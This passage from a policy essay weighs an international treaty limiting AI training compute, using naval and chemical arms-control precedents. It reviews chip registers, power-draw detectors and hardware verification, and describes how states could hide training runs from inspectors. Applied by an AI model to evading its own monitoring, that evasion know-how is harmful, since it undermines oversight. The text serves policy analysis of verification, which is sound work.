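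These sites therefore resemble battleships less than their size suggests. Satellites can find New Carlisle, but they can't show whether a twenty-fifth of it is being used for a prohibited run. A developer could also do the run somewhere much less conspicuous. A 100-megawatt facility, about the smallest that Epoch AI tries to track in the United States, could complete a run of about 2.5 × $10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days. A developer willing to take a year could do the original run with about 8,000 chips and 10 megawatts.

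Splitting the run between several sites would make each site smaller still. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training could let clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Seven such clusters would be enough for this run. The chips must exchange a great deal of data during training, so a divided run is harder to organise and probably less efficient, but leading companies keep publishing ways to reduce this traffic.

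Larger runs are easier to notice. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × $10^{26}$ FLOP, as the largest training run for which it has an estimate. On the same assumptions, that run would need about 160,000 chips and nearly 200 megawatts, or a fifth of New Carlisle's capacity. Developers have disclosed little about their newest models, which may well have used more compute. If a treaty prohibited only runs of $10^{27}$ FLOP and above, its monitors would at least be looking for runs that few sites in the world could complete within 90 days.

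### The same chips, a different job

Unlike a battleship, a data centre can change its function with the software its users run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and training and the other half to serve customers. If it had switched the customer half to training, it would have had enough chips for about 27 runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP at once.

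The real number would be lower, because a cluster built to serve customers may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. OpenAI would also lose its income while its customers waited. Still, the switch could take hours or days, and the chips would work as well for training as those already used for it, whereas a converted liner was inferior to a purpose-built warship.

One company can also turn a data centre over to another without moving any chips. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent the entire site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Both companies announced enough for analysts to follow their plans, but Epoch AI says such arrangements are often secret. A treaty that gave each country a ceiling would also need a rule for which country's total includes a rented data centre. Naval negotiators rarely had to deal with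 this problem, because navies did not rent out their battleships. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American owner, the chips could arguably count towards the total of any of the three countries.

### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

A compute threshold works only while training a dangerous model takes more compute than the threshold allows. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three every year, matching a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today will take about 3,600 in two years, and those chips will draw little more than 4 megawatts.

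Published estimates of this rate vary widely. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The two lower rates in the table are yearly averages for 2012 to 2023, calculated from totals in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Upper limit for small models, from a total gain of less than 100 times | 21,000 | 14,000 |
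| 2.5 times | Earlier estimate of a total gain of 22,000 times | 13,000 | 5,200 |
| 3 times | Low end of Barnett's range | 11,000 | 3,600 |
| 60 times | High end of Barnett's range | 540 | 9 |

At the slowest estimated rate, a violator would still need a substantial data centre after two years, while at the fastest, the hardware would fit in a single office. No treaty based on counting chips could last long at the fastest rate, so it matters a good deal which estimate is right.

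The spread is partly due to limited data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models with similar estimated capabilities, looks for later ones that needed less training compute, and fits a line to them, which can take as few as three models. Developers have also become more secretive about how much compute they use, which makes new data harder to get.

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that a good part of the measured progress depends on using more compute. They removed modern improvements from a small language model, one or several at a time, and found that all of them together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They also compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTM networks. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, with an LSTM needing 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times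 as much to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress at small scale has been much slower than others assumed. If they are right, a developer restricted to small runs would benefit less from new algorithms than the usual estimates imply, and a treaty that stopped runs from growing might slow algorithmic progress too. But their models had no more than about 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate to large runs. A run on 32,000 chips would also be large compared with their experiments. And a cheat can start with the transformer, so the treaty's effect would depend on how scale-dependent the next discovery is, which nobody knows.

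A follower can also save compute by learning which of its competitors' experiments worked and skipping many of the others. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. They put the share at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

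A developer can also take training data from a rival's finished product. Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. MiniMax could use these exchanges as training material. Data would make a poor unit for a treaty partly because developers can produce it with a model or copy it from a competitor, and partly because the number of files is a weak measure of how useful they are.

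Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. In practice, they would have to keep track of the relatively few researchers who can advance the frontier, and he suggests that inspectors could interview them regularly. Competition for these researchers is intense. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, delivered soup by hand to researchers he wanted for Meta. If several of the best disappeared into a secret programme, others would probably notice.

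Skilled staff are scarce in much the way that large guns and armour were. But researchers can emigrate, keep a project secret or switch to other work the next day, and no government that respects civil liberties could limit them as treaties limited warship tonnage. They are also a smaller part of the cost than their pay suggests. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at about 9.7 billion dollars, of which 4.1 billion went on training models and 2.7 billion on running them for customers. That leaves less than a third for staff and everything else. Control over researchers would also matter less if AI systems came to do most of the research.

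### What remains after the run

A treaty could require a government to destroy a prohibited model, as the 1922 treaty did with surplus battleships, but no one yet knows how to confirm that every copy is gone, so even a government that had deleted them all could not prove it. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly available models at around one terabyte, which a fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second could transmit in about a quarter of an hour. Training also puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions.

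According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone with a copy can run it on only a few. Hardware still limits how widely a thief could use the model, since one copy will not do as much as the thousands a large company can run, but it no longer limits who has the capability at all. Barnett therefore wants a treaty to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because afterwards governments might have to monitor even small clusters.

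Small clusters can also improve an existing model, because models solve harder problems when they use more computation on each answer. Daley warned that training thresholds miss this method, known as inference scaling. Barnett answers that if dangerous capabilities require a lot of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor.

That answer depends on inference staying expensive, but Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Its *Data Insights* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which the raw computing power of the chips grew only 2.6-fold, so a count of chips would have missed much of the increase.

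### A cap on chips or a cap on runs

At first sight, an AI treaty could copy both of the Washington Treaty's limits on capital ships. A cap on a country's stock of chips would replace the limit on a fleet's total tonnage, and a cap on the size of training runs would replace the 35,000-ton limit on each ship.

A country's stock of chips resembles warship tonnage much more closely than its training runs do. Chips are physical objects that last for years, so inspectors who miss one this month may find it the next. Inspectors can also add up a country's H100-equivalents without knowing what the chips are doing. A training run lasts a few months and leaves behind a file that does not show how much compute the run used. To enforce a cap on runs, inspectors would have to monitor what the chips do or rely on records of it.

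A treaty that capped the compute used in each training run would also have to add up all the compute that had gone into a model and its predecessors. Otherwise, a developer could train a model up to the threshold, stop, and start another run from the same weights, repeating this to reach any total. The treaty would probably also have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, or a developer could shift part of the work from training to data generation.

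A cap on chip stocks is a poor way to prevent a particular training run. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 1.3 × $10^{22}$ operations in a year, so any country with about 8,000 of them could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in that time. To rule out such a run by limiting hardware alone, a treaty would have to restrict each country to about 1 per cent of the number of chips in Meta's largest data centre. Most commercial AI services would have to close, even though the treaty would have no reason to forbid what nearly all of them do.

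Each cap therefore suits a different aim. If governments mainly want to preserve a balance of power, they could give each side a share of the world's chips, much as the naval powers agreed on a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. A side that hid 32,000 chips would gain little if its rival openly had ten million. If governments want to stop anyone from building a model they consider too dangerous, they need a cap on training runs rather than a ratio, because the first such model may do the damage whoever owns it. A side could defeat that cap with 32,000 hidden chips.

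Governments could combine the two by limiting training runs and registering the hardware that could be used for them. Barnett's plan, which takes roughly this approach, would prohibit training above a threshold, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and allow existing models to keep running. The register would support the threshold as published fleet lists supported the naval limits, but the threshold would still depend on inspectors seeing what the chips do.

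A cap on chip stocks would need a unit that accounts for improving technology. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. A limit measured in H100-equivalents would have covered that whole increase, whereas a limit on the number of chips would have missed part of it. Neither would have covered the gains from better software for running models.

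### Why chip factories are the better point of control

The naval powers limited ships but not shipyards because a finished battleship was easy enough to find. The finished product is harder to find with AI, so the case for controlling production is stronger. Every advanced chip comes from one of a few factories, where inspectors could count it and record its serial number before anyone could hide it. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold.

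Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They would track chips through the supply chain rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to link many small sites into one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors must show both that known data centres have accounted for their work and that no one has a large hidden collection of chips. Production records would help with the second. If a factory had shipped a million chips to a country and inspectors could find only 900,000, they would know that 100,000 were missing, even if they didn't know where to look.

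The records would have to be very accurate. Companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. A 1 per cent error in that quarter's records would amount to 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Smuggling on the scale that the Malaysian trade figures suggest would be a bigger problem. At the hardware prices in Epoch AI's cost model, 3 billion dollars would buy equipment that draws about 115 megawatts, which could support nearly three such runs at once.

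Inspecting a chip factory would also expose less of what governments most want to protect than inspecting a data centre would. A rival that counted finished chips would learn nothing about a country's models or how its armed forces and intelligence services use AI. It would learn commercial information, including order sizes and perhaps production methods, but governments can limit an inspection to what leaves the factory, as they did under the INF Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors in general as highly integrated with the armed forces, but in their terms a factory is less integrated than a data centre.

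Dual use is still a difficulty with AI chips, because the factories that make them also make processors for phones and laptops and could shift production between them within months. A treaty would need a technical definition of an AI chip, and designers would make chips that fell just short of it. Inspectors could at least physically examine and test the chips, which is more than they could do with an algorithm.

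Chips already in use are a more serious gap, because factory records kept from now on would not cover them. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 600 simultaneous runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the new computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock keeps growing at that rate, chips sold before a register began would make up only about 16 per cent of it two years later. That would not stop a cheat, who needs a certain number of chips whatever their share of the total, and old chips can work for several years. A register would therefore have to include as many of the existing large clusters as inspectors could find.

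Chip production is concentrated in a few places, which makes factories easy to monitor but also makes a bargain harder to reach. In 1922 each of the five powers built its own battleships, so each had something to give up. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan and are made with machines from the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea, all of which are politically closer to the United States than to China. Huawei accounted for only about 3 per cent of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. China might see a limit on production as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, and would have good reason to keep building its own factories. It would presumably want something in return for accepting a lower share, as Japan did in 1922.

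Production controls would also take time to work. If every advanced chip factory stopped tomorrow, developers could still train larger models by moving the chips they already had from other work. The naval building holiday was slow to work too, but navies in 1922 could not quickly improve an old battleship, whereas better algorithms can make an existing data centre more capable without new hardware.

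## Whether inspectors could tell permitted computing from prohibited computing

A cap on training runs works only if inspectors can find out what the chips are doing. Suppose a treaty prohibits undeclared runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, and the owner of a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents declares that it only serves customers. A prohibited run would take about a third of those chips for 90 days, or fewer chips for longer. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips did the declared work and nothing else.

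Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to tell permitted computing from prohibited computing: security features in the chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, they conclude that each could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance. But they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

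The three methods that rely on people need the least preparation. They could also expose a hidden data centre, which devices installed at declared data centres cannot do. But their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the violator.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none of them leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately. The count would show how much computing the site could do, but not what the chips were being used for. It would also show a rival how much computing power the country could redirect in a crisis, and where to find it.

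A less intrusive proposal is to verify roughly where each chip is. Servers in known places would send it messages and time the replies, since a distant chip can't reply as fast as a nearby one. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need chips with better protection against tampering.

### Measuring power

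When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Even on a single chip, training differs from inference because it updates the model's weights. Four studies from 2026 tested whether an observer could recognise training from such differences.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded training, inference and non-AI computing, and used the recordings to teach a program to tell the three apart. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector from recordings of permitted work alone. It flagged anything that looked different from those recordings, so it needed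 no examples of cheating. Kimpson then tested it on recordings of open and disguised training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to recognise training from the power draw of a whole facility, but they had no real measurements, so they used simulated ones.

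| Study | Sample | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip; 930 five-second recordings; 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work | 97% accuracy on models the program had not seen | Caught at least 99% of the time for three disguises and 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | One chip; 23.4 hours; one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within 3 seconds |
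| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, up to eight at once; 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of runs caught, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of five-minute readings caught, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

These demonstrations were very small. The largest measured setup had eight chips, while a prohibited run in the example would use about 32,000. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each measured a single H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, so their results may not carry over to other hardware. Rahman and Tajdari did test other hardware. A program trained on data from one type of data-centre chip was consistently more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but programs trained on data from consumer chips often did worse than a coin toss on data-centre ones.

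Inspectors would also have to stop the operator from corrupting the data each method relies on. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't falsify the chips' readings, which would require tamper-proof hardware that doesn't yet exist in a form that rival states would trust. Kimpson's sensor is outside the operator's control, but his method needs recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make those recordings, the detector may later miss hidden training.

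The number of false alarms would grow with the number of chips at a site. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but 100,000 such chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Because a large run needs thousands of chips, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that raised one at the same time. None of these studies tested such a rule on a real cluster.

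More encouragingly, disguising training makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The only disguise that defeated the facility-level detector used 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train small models to the same standard. If large runs needed the same proportion of extra compute, one that normally takes 32,000 chips would need between 62,000 and 117,000, which is most of the chips in the example data centre and perhaps more than it has. The owner would then have trouble explaining why it was providing so little service to its customers.

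The facility-level detector identifies training by a regular rhythm in the power draw. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off, so inspectors would need a way to investigate alarms.

### Records and network traffic

The owner could keep a register of what each chip did and let inspectors check it. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Inspectors would need to account for only enough of the chips' time that the remainder would be too little for a prohibited run.

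A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on the assumptions used for the 32,000-chip run. The example site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so inspectors could rule out such a run in that period by confirming how a little more than two-thirds of those chip-hours were used. Their job becomes much harder if a violator spreads the run over a year, because they would then have to confirm the use of more than 92 per cent of 876 million chip-hours.

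To check the register, inspectors could install devices that copy the data passing between the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. The traffic would provide evidence of what ran, but someone would still have to decide whether that computing was permitted. The traffic would also contain customers' data and the developer's trade secrets, so giving it to a foreign government would be unacceptable.

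*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes a way to check recorded traffic without revealing its contents to the inspectors. The owner would keep the traffic and give the inspectors only its hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files. Almost any change to a file produces a different hash. The inspectors could later pick records at random, and the owner would have to produce files that matched those hashes. A sealed computer would then examine the files and release only an answer in a form both sides had agreed on beforehand.

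Cankaya believes engineers could add such a system to existing data centres using components already on the market, and hopes it would cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. But the paper is a draft with a request for readers to point out mistakes, and the gateway is only a schematic. Neither the paper nor the schematic includes a test of the whole system in a working data centre.

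### Re-running part of the work

The sealed computer would check a record by repeating the calculation it describes. If the owner claims that a group of chips answered customers' questions for an hour, the computer can run the same model on the same questions and check whether the answers match. This would confirm that the declared work could have produced the recorded traffic, and expose an owner who had invented customers to hide a training run.

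Random sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose a violator has to falsify 5,000 records and inspectors re-run one record in every thousand. The chance that they miss all the false ones is

$$0.999^{5000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

Inspectors could re-run recorded computations to check the records, but this might not expose every false one. Baker and colleagues list detecting code written to fool such a check as an unsolved problem. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the two sides would need to agree on how large a difference to accept.

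Both sides would have to trust the computer that re-runs the computations. The owner would need to be sure it won't leak the model, and the inspectors would need to be sure its reports are accurate. Scher and Thiergart describe mutually trusted computing infrastructure as "a tall order".

Re-running also makes power readings more informative, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found when they asked how much computing a power meter can rule out, whatever kind of computing it is. Their answer is limited by the fact that one operation can use much more energy than another, depending on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. They measure the hidden work that a meter can't exclude as a fraction, β, of the work the chips could do at full capacity in the declared format. If energy were the only constraint, it would be

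$$\beta = h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,C_{\max}}$$

Declared work takes up a share $h$ of capacity. Each declared operation might use anywhere from $r_{\text{low}}$ to $r_{\text{high}}$ in energy, and a hidden operation would use at least $r_{\text{hidden}}$. The chips could perform $C_{\max}$ operations, and the energy used by overheads such as cooling and idling is uncertain by $\Delta E_0$. If declared work fills half the capacity and $r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}$ is a fifth of $r_{\text{hidden}}$, the uncertainty about declared work's energy use alone leaves room for hidden work worth 10 per cent of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

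On Nvidia's older A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The researchers also constructed a schedule with a β of at least 0.41. With the tightest additional checks, including the ability to re-run declared work under known conditions, β fell to 0.059.

If these figures carried over to the example data centre, a schedule that hid 0.41 would let the owner complete about three prohibited runs in 90 days. At 0.059, the owner could complete less than half of one run in that time and would need more than six months to finish it. These estimates are rough, because some of the hidden operations might be in formats that are poor for training. Still, a power meter alone is a weak check on the quantity of computing, though it can be a good check on the type. The method also assumes that the declared work ran,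 which inspectors can't confirm with a meter.

### Chips that report on themselves

In principle, a chip could do much of this checking itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes several levels of complexity. The simplest chip would have a meter that counted clock cycles or a similar measure of activity. A more complex chip could identify the type of work it was doing, for instance from how steadily it ran and how it communicated with other chips. The most complex could prove particular facts about a program without revealing its code or data.

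Nvidia already sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which protects a program and its data from the owner of the machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a stronger safeguard, a separate processor sealed in with the AI chip that could report reliably on the chip's past activity and restrict what it does in future. A treaty could then let inspectors use the processor to check only whether the chip had taken part in a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but it remains a proposal.

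Rival governments would be reluctant to trust a processor that one of them had designed. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the processor together, or that each bloc could supply its own and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

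Inspectors would also have to watch the factory that made the processors. Aarne and Petrie would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Someone stealing a finished model might need to tamper with only one device, which would have a one in a thousand chance of being tested. These guarantees would therefore be better at preventing a large secret training run than at preventing the theft of a model's weights.

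### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that progress in monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. Better monitoring lets a rival learn more than whether a country is complying, so governments restrict what the monitors may see. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the treaty use to demand more inspection, and that inspection would reveal still more. The argument extends Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and Daley thinks AI will make the trade-off worse. The analysis that detects a prohibited run can also find secrets in data that look harmless, and a government must consider what future systems could extract from data its rival stores today.

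The power experiments support the first step of this argument. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of neural networks and even their weights. A government might reasonably worry that a foreign sensor on its chips' power cables, installed to detect training, would also be used to extract information about its models.

But monitoring can improve without becoming more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor took ten million readings a second, but their program worked almost as well with 1/256 as many. The simulated facility meter needed only two readings a second. A meter that slow should reveal much less about a model, although these studies did not measure how much less. It would still show when a company was training and for how long, which is the kind of secondary information Daley is concerned about.

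Some methods are designed to disclose only whether the owner complied. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cankaya treats them as a possible replacement for the sealed computer once they are mature enough. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets.

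Inspectors cannot yet tell permitted computing from prohibited computing. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points to a proven limit on how far anyone can shorten the checking of computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy doesn't matter. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed a zero-knowledge check of inference using little computing power.

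Even if a check reveals nothing but its answer, a series of answers can reveal a pattern. A data centre that reports every hour whether it is running a declared training run gives a rival 8,760 yes-or-no answers a year, from which the rival can reconstruct the developer's schedule. A treaty could limit this leak by requiring less frequent reports. Monthly reports would give the rival at most twelve answers a year, but about three would still arrive during a 90-day run, enough to give some warning.

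Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent tests of minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced how much a check reveals beyond its result in six narrowly defined tasks. These tests suggest that more assurance does not always require exposing more secrets. As Daley acknowledges, they do not show that a whole treaty regime could protect secrets from a hostile state that repeats its questions and combines the answers with satellite images, hiring records and other intelligence.

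Not every treaty proposal tries to limit what monitors pass on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which a technical body would pass all the information it received to the United States, unfiltered. Daley's argument applies fully to this design, because any other country that admitted the monitors would also be admitting American intelligence analysts.

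The political half of his argument is harder to answer with technology. During negotiations on a nuclear test ban, scientists worked out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This would be difficult, but nobody knew exactly how difficult. Opponents of the ban stressed that it was possible, while supporters stressed the difficulty. The AI experiments could be used in the same way. Supporters of a treaty could correctly cite an accuracy of 98 per cent from Rahman and Tajdari's paper, and opponents could just as correctly cite 43 per cent.

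Daley recommends that rival countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, using agreed assumptions about how a violator might behave. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Because AI hardware changes quickly, he wants much shorter rounds, which could begin unofficially. Joint tests would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close, though governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

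### Separate sites for training

Inspectors' work would be easier if training and inference took place in visibly different buildings. A treaty could require developers to do all large training runs at declared sites and use those sites for nothing else. Missiles became easier to limit once they no longer shared launch sites with space rockets, though that separation was accidental.

Training AI at separate sites would make violations easier to detect and limit what inspections reveal. Inspectors could examine a training site closely without seeing the customers, intelligence work and military operations that a mixed data centre might serve. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the training site would be less integrated. But it would still hold the developer's most valuable models and methods, and a rival would know which site to target for theft or attack.

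Inspectors would also have to check that nobody was training at the inference sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest making those sites unsuitable for training by dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A user's question and the model's answer are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but the updates that chips exchange in a large training run are not. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it would probably take only minor changes to existing technology. A more ambitious version would require developing a chip that can do only inference.

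Neither measure would separate the two activities completely. A group of 128 chips could still fine-tune a model, and better methods of distributed training need less communication. Developers also increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing those answers is inference, so part of a training run could look like serving customers. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings included three kinds of training, but not reinforcement learning.

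Companies would also lose flexibility, because they now move chips between training and inference as demand changes. But separation would make a permitted site slower to convert to prohibited work. If the owner had to rewire thousands of connections before starting a large training run, inspectors could watch for the rewiring. Converting the site would then be more like converting a liner into a warship at a shipyard than like changing a program.

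### Checking size and checking purpose

The experiments distinguish one kind of computation from another, but there is little reason to expect that a power meter could tell military from civilian work, which they do not do. An army that trains a model to recognise tanks performs much the same operations as a company that trains one to recognise cars. A 97 per cent success rate at identifying training is therefore no evidence that inspectors could enforce a ban on military AI.

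To check purpose, inspectors would need to know what a model learned from or what people asked it to do. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and says that the total compute used in training would reveal little about it. His system would record a model's inputs and outputs so that a sealed computer could search them for forbidden uses. An army would have to let this computer, which its rival had helped design, read its requests, and both sides would have to agree on what counts as a forbidden request.

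The amount of computing involved is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues designed their six methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Targeting models need far fewer chips, and many of the chips that run them will be inside weapons.

If a treaty limits the size of training runs, inspectors do not have to determine what a run is for. But Baker and colleagues caution that a treaty can fail to achieve its aim even if inspectors can verify compliance with its technical rules perfectly. A run below the limit might produce a dangerous model, especially as algorithms become more efficient.

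A size limit would also have to apply to military data centres, since a government could otherwise move a prohibited training run to an exempt one. Governments would therefore have to admit foreign monitoring equipment to some of their most secret buildings, but the equipment would need to measure only how much training took place there, not its purpose.

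## What a limit would cost the civilian economy

The remaining objection to a limit on AI is that it may take too much away from civilians, which better inspection would not change. Cancelling a model might deprive millions of people of something useful. The naval powers had little reason to worry about this in 1922, because cancelling a battleship freed money for other things and few civilians missed the ship.

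### Savings from the naval treaty

In March 1922 Austen Chamberlain, the leader of the House of Commons, told Parliament that the Washington Conference would probably save Britain more than £10 million in 1922–23, and that cancelling four capital ships would eventually save at least £30 million (Hansard 1922). The navy's budget was then roughly £80 million a year. Two years later it was under £60 million, although general cuts in public spending explain part of the fall.

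The £30 million was a gross figure, because the treaty also let Britain build two new battleships, Nelson and Rodney, at about £7.5 million each. Scrapping twenty old ships saved less. According to Hansard (1926), the ones in reserve had cost about £100,000 a year each to maintain, which suggests a saving of around £2 million a year at most. But interest on government debt was about £1 million a day, according to the naval history website Navy General Board, so ministers welcomed even modest savings.

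According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States gave up the most capital ship tonnage, at 771,000 tons, compared with 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. Not all of the savings were due to the treaty, since Congress was reluctant to pay for ships anyway. Even in 1936, the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength before 1942.

The losses fell on the arms industry. Four private shipyards, three of them on the Clyde, lost the orders for the cancelled British ships. Armstrong Whitworth, one of the main makers of guns and armour, ran into such trouble that it merged much of its business with Vickers in 1927, though a disastrous paper mill in Newfoundland was also to blame. British armour production shrank so far that in 1938 the Admiralty had to order plate from Czechoslovakia. These losses are hard to total because shipbuilding was already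 in a slump. But the government had been the only customer, and it could have compensated the yards out of what it saved.

### What the chemical treaty cost industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention reached into civilian business, and its direct costs were tiny. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999) gives the US Commerce Department's estimates for American industry. The department expected 2,201 companies to spend a combined $378,000 or so a year on declarations. Forty inspections a year, at $54,172 each, would add $2.17 million. The total of about $2.5 million equaled roughly one dollar for every $24,000 of American chemical exports.

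The estimate left out indirect costs, such as lost working time or a leaked trade secret, and was rough because its inspection figure came from just two mock inspections. The Bureau also kept the cost down by reading the Convention narrowly. If three plants on one site made 90, 30 and 10 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold, the site had nothing to declare, because no single plant had exceeded the threshold. An AI treaty that copied this reading would exempt a training run split between several data centres.

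FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* puts the loss of trade secrets first among chemical companies' concerns, ahead of legal liability, trade and the cost of compliance. Opponents of ratification stressed this risk. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that as many as 8,000 companies might have to report, and that trial inspections had already shown how confidential information could leak.

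The large manufacturers supported the treaty anyway, partly because they had helped to write it. Fred Webber, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate that his industry had worked on the inspection rules and "put those protocols to live-fire tests over and over again", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. American law also penalized leaks of companies' confidential information, and the Commerce Department kept their declarations on a computer network not connected to any other.

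Chemical companies also had a trade reason to support the Convention, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it. Webber said in a letter, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, that American companies could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" if the United States failed to ratify. That was a lobbyist's figure, but even $100 million would have been about forty times the estimated yearly cost of complying. The industry also had a public image to repair after Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam.

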